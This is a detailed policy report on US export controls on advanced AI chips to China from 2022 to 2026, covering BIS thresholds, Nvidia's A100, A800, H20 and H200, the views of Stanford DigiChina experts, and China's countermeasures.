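# The Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on US Semiconductor Export Controls

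## The Stanford program and the US chip controls

The Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance is a research program at Stanford University. It houses the DigiChina Project, which translates Chinese technology policy into English and analyzes it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The restrictions are technical, and the US government has changed them often, sometimes reversing itself within months. DigiChina has published specialists' judgments on them alongside translations of Chinese policy documents.

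### The program and DigiChina

DigiChina started informally, according to its editor-in-chief, Graham Webster, in Stanford University's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, an interview from before the 2020 US election. People at several think tanks, consultancies and universities wanted to explain Chinese laws and bureaucratic language to readers who couldn't read Chinese, and they took the idea to New America, a US think tank. DigiChina's publications go back to 2017. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University was a cofounder, and the Leiden Asia Centre became a partner.

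Webster brought DigiChina to Stanford in 2019, according to his Stanford staff biography, *Graham Webster*, which places the project at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation. All new work appeared at Stanford from March 2021, according to New America's notice of the move (2021). Webster runs DigiChina. Andrew Grotto was director of the wider program when Stanford's Cyber Policy Center launched, according to DigiChina's *Introducing the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*.

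DigiChina is based on the observation that much Chinese policy is public for anyone who can read it. By the time of the interview, more than 40 people had contributed to over 80 translations and analyses. They included professors, students, and government and industry analysts, many of whom gave their time while employed elsewhere. DigiChina also coordinated with other groups on translations. It publishes forums as well, which are articles in which several invited specialists each give a short signed response to one event or document. Each response is the writer's own opinion and does not represent the views of Stanford or the other contributors, and a forum is not a survey of the field.

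### What the October 2022 controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released the first set of chip controls on October 7, 2022. They require exporters to get a license, and BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the reasons for the controls, citing China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design (including nuclear weapons) and surveillance. Older controls mostly applied only when a seller knew of a military use. BIS argued that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry made this hard to know, so it controlled sales to the whole country.

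Under the BIS rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800.

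A separate control depends on how a product will be used. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A supplier who knows that certain chips or computer parts will go into such a machine in China needs a license, even if those items fall well below the chip threshold.

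BIS controlled chipmaking equipment in the same two ways. It put specified advanced machines on its control list, and it required a license for any item subject to US export rules, however ordinary, if the exporter knew the item would help make advanced chips at a factory in China. "Advanced" means logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less. License applications for factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or certain partner countries could get case-by-case review.

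The controls cover expertise as well as hardware. "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and American companies, need a license to ship, help ship or service items for advanced chip production in China, even when the items are foreign and outside US export rules.

The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips made outside the United States. Most advanced chips are made abroad, chiefly in Taiwan, so a control on American exports alone would miss them. Under the rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to US law if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. In October 2022, BIS wrote two new versions of the rule, one for advanced chips bound for China and one for supercomputers. It also extended an existing version to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, the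 US list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. The 28 included SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and several national supercomputing centers. Chinese chip designers now also needed a US license to send certain chip designs from China to a foreign factory.

### Three Nvidia chips against the thresholds

Nvidia's A100 was a standard chip for training AI models in 2022. Its data sheet lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its NVLink connection to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold. The A100 therefore met both conditions and needed a license.

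Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It left the arithmetic speed unchanged, so the A800 also scores 4,992. But the test required both conditions, and the A800 no longer met the one for connection speed, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license. BIS had reason to consider connection speed, because developers train large models across many chips that constantly exchange results. Even with the slower connection, though, the A800 was still a serious AI chip because its arithmetic was just as fast.

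In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed altogether. It kept the 4,800 score under the name total processing performance and added a second measure, performance density, which is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. (Density matters because a buyer could otherwise assemble many small, efficient chips that each stay under the limit.) For data-center chips the new thresholds were:

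- full control at a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92;
- a lesser tier, with some exports possible after advance notice to BIS, at 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The A800 now exceeded the limits, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down version of its H100 chip. Specifications that circulated when Nvidia announced the H20 in November 2023 listed 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 148 × 16 = 2,368. Dividing that by the 814 square millimeters of the H100's silicon gives a performance density of about 2.9. The H20's total is far below 4,800. It exceeds 1,600, but the chip's density is too low for either threshold that starts there. The density does fall between 1.6 and 5.92, where the controls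 apply to totals of at least 2,400, but the H20 is 32 points short, or a little over one percent.

| Chip | Connection (GB/s) | Total processing performance | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Outside | License needed |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside | Outside |

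Nvidia reduced the H20's performance density by keeping the large H100 design but using fewer working cores, which lowered processing speed without shrinking the chip. The rules no longer limited connection speed, so the H20 could have a faster link than the A100. Neither 2023 measure covered memory, and the Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as optimized for memory bandwidth and for inference (running models after training).

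### The changes from 2023 to 2025

Besides setting new thresholds, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) October 2023 revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), extended the chip controls beyond China to a wider set of countries that the US government treats as security or diversion risks. It also applied a presumption of denial to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company is located. That provision came into dispute in 2026. Some businesses had complained that only a handful of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. It told those who wanted more notice that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

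In December 2024, BIS restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. AI chips need this fast, stacked memory to keep their processors supplied with data, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some experts see it as a key chokepoint for China's own AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment and added 140 Chinese organizations to the Entity List. Because of the rule's reach, the memory controls also applied to South Korean firms operating in China.

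The AI diffusion rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was much more ambitious. It was meant to stop China from obtaining computing power through third countries, and it divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were exempt from licensing. The rule capped the total computing power that each company could send to most other countries, with a separate route for data centers that BIS had approved in advance. China, Russia and North Korea stayed under a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models.

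Exporters never had to meet the diffusion rule's compliance deadline of May 15, 2025. Two days before it, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry and US allies had protested against the rule. The promised replacement did not follow immediately, and most of the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another year and a half.

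BIS reversed its position on the H20 in the same months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports to China of the chip, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 chip control, needed a license. BIS did not have to rewrite the thresholds, because the regulations let it impose a license requirement by notifying a company directly. According to Nvidia's securities filing that month, the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use covered by the 2022 supercomputer control.

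The halt lasted about three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes a quiet reversal in which the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. Supporters of looser controls argued that sales would keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers. Some former officials objected that the government was trading a national security decision for revenue or trade concessions. The arrangement's legality was also uncertain, because the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licenses.

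### The H200 and the question of ownership

In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register 2026). The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By Nvidia's published figures, the H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than six times that of the H20 and more than three times the level that had required a license since 2022. BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

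An applicant for an export license must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the total sent to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount of the same product that US customers have received. The buyer cannot be a military user and must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export.

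That last condition means chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the government used this detour to collect a 25 percent tariff. The tariff appears to avoid the constitutional problem with the H20 deal because it is a duty on imports, not a tax on exports.

The January rule left a presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. On paper, a Chinese firm could therefore have a better chance of getting a license for H200s at home than for its branch in Malaysia. At least some sellers had also become unsure whether such subsidiaries needed a license at all, because the unenforced diffusion rule had codified some of BIS's earlier guidance. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that advanced chips such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation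 need a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) presents this as the end of an 18-month gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips freely. Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. The 2023 rule gives them some support because it already referred to ultimate parents, but the license requirement was weak while sellers doubted it and officials did not press it.

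### Remote access and the position in December 2026

All of these rules governed where chips went, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in a data center outside China, in Malaysia for instance. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to close this route, but the administration acted first, in November 2026. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Agencies responsible for a rule don't usually announce that others wrote it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just publicly complained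 that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details. Since November 19, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will serve a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in combined total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. Sites that share their workloads over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading Chinese customers across linked buildings. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American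 companies there, and formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

At the start of December 2026, the most advanced chips, including Blackwell, remain under a presumption of denial for China, while the H200 and weaker chips remain eligible for case-by-case licensing under the January rule. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 20 that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, and BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until January 19. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists Senate bills that would go further, including one to let Congress review chip licenses and another to press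 the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

By May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. But in mid-July the head of BIS told Congress that exports of the H200 to China were still minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's sales of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company has since stopped shipping them, though the January rule still allows it to apply for licenses.

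## What the program's experts expected of the controls

No DigiChina forum on the October 2022 controls has been found, though its forums are suited to such events. The archive of DigiChina's newsletter starts in January 2023 and lists ten items up to May 2025, none of them about the US chip controls. They cover subjects such as Chinese rules on generative AI, cross-border data transfers and China's cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory maker. The two publications on Webster's Stanford University page date from August 2020 and August 2022, before the controls.

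The program therefore has no known forecast from the autumn of 2022. Webster discussed the controls in 2025, and Paul Triolo, a DigiChina contributor, has written about them for other publications. The forecasts from 2022 come from specialists outside the program. By 2025 it was widely known that DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had released a model close to the best American ones, so judgments made after that are partly explanations of something that had already happened.

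### What a panel of invited experts can show

DigiChina's *Forum* of May 2025, typical of the format, published seven responses by eight specialists to a speech about AI by China's leader, Xi Jinping. Two of the responses mentioned US technology controls. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, and Triolo interpreted the same official summary differently. Loke thought China's leaders expected to compete by getting AI widely adopted, while Triolo thought they were responding to what they probably saw as an existential threat from falling behind.

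The forum shows that informed people disagree, and on what grounds. It can't show which opinion is more common among specialists, because DigiChina chose whom to invite. Nearly all of the eight came from research and policy organizations, and none gave an affiliation with a chip company. They also attached no probabilities or deadlines to what they wrote about chips. A claim like "China's chipmaking will suffer" is hard to prove wrong unless it names a specific outcome and date, such as "China's largest chipmaker will not sell a 5-nanometer chip by 2026."

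One-line affiliations are also incomplete. The forum listed Triolo as an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute. In 2022 he was a senior vice president at Albright Stonebridge Group, according to The China Project's *What does the CHIPS Act mean for U.S.-China semiconductor competition?* The firm is a consultancy, and such work teaches a person how chip companies plan, but it can also mean having clients who lose money under export controls. His essays for other publications are likewise his own work, not the program's.

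### Would China lose access to AI chips?

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, explained the thinking behind the October 2022 controls days after their release, in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Traditional controls tie an item to a weapon. Officials ask, for example, whether a part can withstand radiation or works at a frequency used in military radar. The new controls apply several steps earlier in the supply chain, because modern military equipment depends on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips. Those chips depend on production equipment, software and the services of Americans.

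If that chain holds, blocking the early steps should hold back everything that comes later, including military uses that no official could name in advance. But most of what depends on advanced computing is civilian, so the controls were bound to affect far more than weapons.

The US government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and the restriction became public on September 1, 2022. Critics attacked it for weeks. A ban on sales alone gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Chinese chip designers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the September restriction as a partial disclosure and the October rules as the complete policy. The October rules also limited Chinese designers' access to the equipment and foreign factories they would need, so those designers could not easily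 replace the banned chips.

Martijn Rasser, a technology policy specialist, and Wolf made the case for the policy that December in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022). They called the strategy unprecedented and judged that the Biden administration had got the scope, the scale and above all the timing right, "despite some flaws". Timing matters for such controls because a government can only deny a buyer something that the buyer can't get elsewhere. In 2022 no Chinese company could supply AI chips that matched Nvidia's best.

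Wolf's reasoning is about technology, but China's access to chips also depended on what later US governments chose to allow, which was much harder to foresee. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) call it a paradox that the Trump administration, the most hawkish on trade in generations, is far more willing than President Biden was to sell leading AI chips to China. They add that American chips have helped Chinese developers in their efforts to catch up. They are criticizing how the US government has carried out the policy, which doesn't undermine Wolf's reasoning. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that the policy was never fully tested, because China was never completely cut off from American chips.

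In the May 2025 forum, Triolo expected that the AI diffusion rule, which was then about to take effect, would be an attempt to isolate China from AI development elsewhere and would give Washington a veto over where companies build and use advanced AI. DigiChina sent out the forum on May 5, and BIS abandoned the rule eight days later. Triolo may well have been right about the rule, but his forecast can no longer be tested.

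### Would China's chipmaking stall?

Triolo wrote in *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, an American Affairs essay on Beijing's response to the controls, that one US goal was to keep Chinese firms from moving to "nonplanar" transistors. A transistor is a switch, and a part called the gate turns its current on and off. In older, planar chips, the gate lies on top of a flat channel that carries the current. As transistors shrink, current leaks through the channel even when the switch is off. To limit this leakage, chipmakers raised the channel into a thin fin with the gate around three sides, a design called FinFET. In the next design, gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel completely.

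Most manufacturers switched to FinFET at about the 16/14-nanometer generation, which is where the October 2022 controls on logic chips begin. But SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had started producing FinFET chips in 2019. The controls could make further progress slow and expensive, but they came too late to prevent China from making any nonplanar chips, the category that includes FinFET.

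Many people expected more than that, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) quotes some of them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called export controls "a new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries and, over time, even weaken them on the battlefield. Commentators went further and wrote that the controls had "hobbled" China's chip industry. Some had earlier said that the first Trump administration's sanctions had "crippled" and "decimated" Huawei, which now makes China's best-known AI chips.

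A list of confident phrases compiled in 2025 is biased toward those that aged badly, because they are the ones worth quoting. The confidence also had some basis, though it was a mistake to treat a shortage as a permanent defeat. The same article cites reports that the controls left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment, which caused severe bottlenecks and limited the supply of usable chips.

By late 2024, Triolo was also warning against overconfidence about China's progress. Analysts who had taken apart SMIC's advanced chips put the company only three years behind TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. In a second essay, *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, published in American Affairs, Triolo wrote that such estimates can mislead and that it was getting harder to learn in detail what was happening in China's chip industry. Taking a chip apart reveals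 how small its features are, but not how many chips on each wafer failed, what the working ones cost, or how many the factory can make in a month. A company three years behind in feature size can be much further behind in these other respects.

Supporters of the controls also have a reply to any news of Chinese progress. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a July 2025 article, the chip industry historian Chris Miller points out that the right comparison is with what China would have produced without the controls. On this view, the controls could be working even if Chinese output grew every year. The reasoning is sound, but it makes the policy difficult to judge. Nobody can observe how China would have progressed if it had kept buying foreign equipment freely, so a defender of the controls can always imagine that it would have progressed faster.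 "Stall" was the wrong word for a forecast, and supporters would have done better to say in 2022 how large a delay they expected.

### Would Chinese AI models fall behind?

The expectation that the controls would work rested on scaling laws, the observation that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Miller writes that if the scaling laws held, access to the most advanced chips would be an important precondition for building and using AI at scale. A country without those chips should then fall further behind as models grow.

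Webster had just spent nine days in China, mostly around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, when Hendrix (2025) interviewed him in August for *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*. He said that the United States had designed its chip policy to hold back China's progress, and that people in Chinese AI knew this and treated it as a fact of life. But he also said that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were producing very powerful models by the usual measures, and that China's actual output was "not so far behind at the moment".

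Webster also suggested that the chip ban might have some advantages for China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were all spending enormous sums to build the world's largest computing systems. Chinese companies could not buy the most expensive chips or spend on that scale, so they were investing in other things. Webster said that if the scale of computing power does not bring ultimate victory, China's investments may prove more productive on average.

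The argument that China's cheaper investments are no substitute for the chips it lacks assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models and that the best model will bring a decisive advantage. Webster was agnostic about whether such an advantage is coming and called it a big bet. He also doubted that AI development follows a single path on which one country can be ahead of another. In China he heard much more about improving factories and power grids than about superintelligence. A country with slightly weaker models could still gain more from AI if its companies used them better.

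Webster said it was reasonable for someone at the Pentagon, worried about a possible war, to want a critical advance in AI to happen at home. He advised people to specify what they are worried about and justify it. This advice is useful for judging the chip controls. A good Chinese chatbot is a serious problem if the aim is a long American lead in AI generally, but it is little evidence of success or failure if the aim is to keep the best chips out of Chinese weapons programs.

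Rasser has answered the DeepSeek objection. About a year after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told The Cipher Brief's reporter for *Export Controls Backfire* that the company's engineering was "genuinely impressive". But he described its efficiency as a way to get reasonable performance, compared with the leading models, by adapting what others had already achieved. He attributed much of the gain to better use of computing power when a model is answering questions. On this view, a company with fewer chips can follow closely behind the leaders but cannot replace them.

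DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on Nvidia's H800, a counterpart of the A800 that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence for either side about what a Chinese lab can do without good American chips.

With this reply, Rasser can still claim that computing power matters at the frontier, but concedes a good deal, because a close follower soon has most of what the leader has. In DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group described Chinese models as "approaching the frontier". A lead that small outweighs the drawbacks of the controls only if a short head start is very valuable, which brings the argument back to Webster's big bet.

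### Would US companies and alliances pay the cost?

As early as October 25, 2022, The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) predicted "plenty of unintended consequences" from the new rules. The article was more careful than its headline, and cautioned that it would take time to gauge both the effect on China's ambitions and the damage to the global industry. Many people in the chip industry were surprised that the government had not asked for comments first. BIS's fear of stockpiling was a plausible reason for giving no notice, but it left companies no time to work out the rules before they had to comply.

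Bloomfield and Gordon made a stronger version of the economic objection in July 2026. They call the current controls "the worst of both worlds" because important technology leaks to China while the controls weaken American companies' incentive to invest. A chip company spends heavily on a new design before it sells anything, and that spending is harder to justify if the company loses its Chinese customers. If China gets the technology anyway, the controls discourage investment without delaying China.

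This objection is weaker when AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips it doesn't send to China to other buyers and loses little money. It is stronger for companies that sell chipmaking equipment, since few countries are building advanced factories, and it would become stronger for Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

The other worry was that the United States had acted alone. In 2023 Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that cooperation with other countries was vital to a targeted strategy on advanced chips. Otherwise, a Dutch or Japanese company could sell China the machine that an American company may not, so the American company would lose the sale and China would still get the machine. Miller reports that Japan and the Netherlands did adopt similar restrictions shortly after the United States, and that Taiwan and South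 Korea have also enforced controls, though with loopholes. This counts against the most pessimistic forecasts about alliances. But agreement has been only partial, and senators are still trying to press the Dutch and Japanese governments to match US limits in full. In July 2025, after news of Chinese advances, the website War on the Rocks asked Kilcrease to revisit her argument in *Choking on Export Controls?*

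The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a less commercial danger, that the US and Chinese governments, locked in a race, will find it harder to cooperate on risks that threaten both. In this account, US concern in 2021 and 2022 was at first about anyone misusing advanced AI, and it then narrowed to China. Policymakers came to combine two aims, helping American companies pursue human-level AI and slowing China down. Webster, too, sees a common interest between the two countries in stopping criminals and other small groups from using AI to cause mayhem. Contact over AI has continued despite the controls. Well-known Western AI researchers attended the Shanghai conference in 2025, and Lu wrote a year later that an official US-China dialogue on AI was taking shape.

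### From chips to models: the discussion of July 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on the two most capable models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. It later lifted the controls. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026), this was the first time the government had treated a leading AI model itself as a controlled item. The diffusion rule had also covered models, but it was not enforced. At almost the same time, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released several highly capable open models, which anyone can download.

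Webster moderated the committee's public discussion of these events on July 21. The speakers were Samm Sacks, who studies data governance at New America and Johns Hopkins University, and Kevin Xu, a former Obama administration official who now runs a hedge fund that invests in AI infrastructure. They discussed the reasons for the June controls, China's preference for open models, and the consequences for each country's position in AI. The committee published a video, *Open or Closed*, without a transcript. The committee's written introduction describes a tension in US strategy between spreading open American models to gain influence abroad and restricting access to the most advanced closed ones. Webster and the speakers may not share this view.

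The case for the chip controls does not transfer easily to models. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a few very expensive factories, and a government with influence over those factories can restrict supply. A model is a file that no license requirement can recall once a company has published it, and a US control on a closed American model does not stop a customer from downloading an open Chinese one. The committee's introduction also mentions that the June controls created uncertainty for closed American models, since a foreign business that builds on one now has to consider that Washington might cut off its access.

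Three weeks before the discussion, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. Alvin Graylin is at Stanford, but the article is not a statement by the program. Their conclusion is easier to accept for published models than for chips, where the controls have at least caused shortages. Webster had written in 2025 that neither government seemed to know at what point AI systems should stop being open, and that both were more interested in getting their own companies' open models used around the world.

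## How China's government responded, read from its own documents

### The first reactions

China's first public response to the October 2022 controls was mild. On October 14 a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. The China Semiconductor Industry Association warned of harm to global supply chains. Both statements emphasized damage to the world economy more than damage to China. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, which collected reactions that month, found no coordinated propaganda campaign.

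The government's response was partly due to the Communist Party's five-yearly congress, which opened that Sunday, when nobody in government had a reason to advertise a setback to one of the Party's main goals. Independent commentators were franker, and many wrote that the controls could be devastating. A leading chip-industry account on the messaging app WeChat advised Chinese factories to return to older generations of chips, expand production quickly and prioritize Chinese equipment and materials.

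CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, from spring 2023, gives another reason, that China's response had begun four years earlier. In April 2018 the US government barred ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, from buying American chips because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran. ZTE's production stopped, and the company escaped bankruptcy only when President Trump intervened at Xi's request. That July the science ministry's newspaper published a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, seven of which directly concerned chips. A senior scientist, Tan Tieniu, then told the standing committee of China's legislature in a lecture that the ZTE ban showed the need for chips and software under China's own control. DigiChina published the lecture in English, under Tan's name, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials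 Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

The wish for technological independence is older still. Webster testified to a US congressional commission that Chinese commentators were discussing how to replace Cisco's equipment even before Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. So a 2023 Chinese document calling for homegrown chips is not, by itself, evidence of a reaction to the October 2022 controls.

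### The reasons China gave for its countermeasures

China's later steps were sharper, and they differ in how openly the official texts connect them to US policy.

| Measure | Date | Legal form | Target | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization complaint | December 2022 | Request for consultations, the first stage of a dispute | The October 2022 controls | Names the controls |
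| Micron review | March to May 2023 | Cybersecurity review | Micron's sales to operators of key infrastructure | Security risks |
| Gallium and germanium licensing | July 2023 | Export license requirement | Buyers in all countries | National security |
| Gallium and germanium ban | December 2024 | Export ban | United States | National security; a spokesperson also criticized US export controls |
| Rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Ministry announcements | Foreign buyers, including of some goods made outside China | Diversion, and a new US ownership rule |
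| AI technology controls | October 2026 | Draft changes to an export catalogue | Transfers of 23 AI technologies | Security and misuse |

China's complaint to the World Trade Organization is the response most clearly linked to the chip controls. It also has the least practical effect, because the US government holds that each country judges its own security needs and the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

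The Micron case illustrates DigiChina's method. On March 31, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a review of the products Micron sells in the country. In DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023), Webster translated the whole notice, one long sentence plus a formal closing, and compared it with the published rules for such reviews. Those rules require an operator of key infrastructure to file for review before it buys equipment that could affect national security, and each filing covers one product for one use. The notice did not fit this procedure because it covered everything Micron sold in China.

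Webster thought it quite possible that the regulator had acted on its own initiative. It had done so in 2021, when it announced a review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after the company listed its shares in New York. None of the published triggers for a review clearly applied to DiDi at the time, and the regulator added one afterwards.

The notice does not mention export controls, but Webster found Chinese commentary that made the connection. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, noted that the rules treat supply disruption from "political, diplomatic, and trade factors" as a security risk, and wrote that people who follow the technology contest would understand why the regulator had picked Micron. Chinese trade media accused Micron of lobbying for US restrictions. DigiChina (2023) reported this claim but did not try to verify it. In May, the regulator failed Micron in its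 security review and barred infrastructure operators from buying the company's products. It did not name the risks or the products concerned, according to the South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases*. Retaliation is the most likely explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

The dates of China's controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics, reveal more than the texts. China announced an export licensing requirement three days after the Dutch government published limits on chipmaking equipment. It announced a ban on sales to the United States one day after the US controls on high-bandwidth memory. A ministry can hardly draft such a ban overnight, so it had probably prepared this one in advance and waited for an occasion to announce it. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls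 on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that China also restricted exports of gallium extraction technology in July 2025, six months after first proposing to do so.

A spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) presented the rare-earth controls of October 9, 2025 partly as an answer to a US rule of September 29, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). The US rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, drew the same connection in a post that Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* discusses. China's controls also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule does with American technology. A month later, China suspended its controls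 for a year under a trade truce.

On the same day, China put 14 foreign organizations on its "unreliable entity" list, Caixin (2025) reported. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and has published findings about Huawei's chips. Outsiders rely heavily on that kind of work to assess Chinese chipmaking.

China's ministries sometimes name the American actions they are responding to. In June 2026 MOFCOM (2026) explained new restrictions on US companies as a response to the US government's list of "Chinese military companies". The ministry therefore chose not to mention chip controls in other texts, though its reason could be legal caution, diplomacy or the lack of any connection.

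### State money and the pressure to buy Chinese

China's central government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 with $21 billion and added a second phase of $35 billion in 2019, according to CSIS. In July 2020 it exempted most Chinese chip companies from most import duties and corporate profit taxes, some of them for up to ten years. All of this came before the October 2022 controls. A third phase of the fund followed in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion). It was the largest yet, but the second phase had also been much larger than the first, so we can't tell from its size how much the controls added. After October 2022 the government reportedly considered, then paused, a further subsidy package of more than 1 trillion yuan.

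A US official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" before the controls. CSIS infers that the controls cost the United States little in this respect, because China was going to pursue self-reliance anyway. For China's government, the documents from 2018 to 2020 bear this out. (The official was defending a policy, but the documents were public.)

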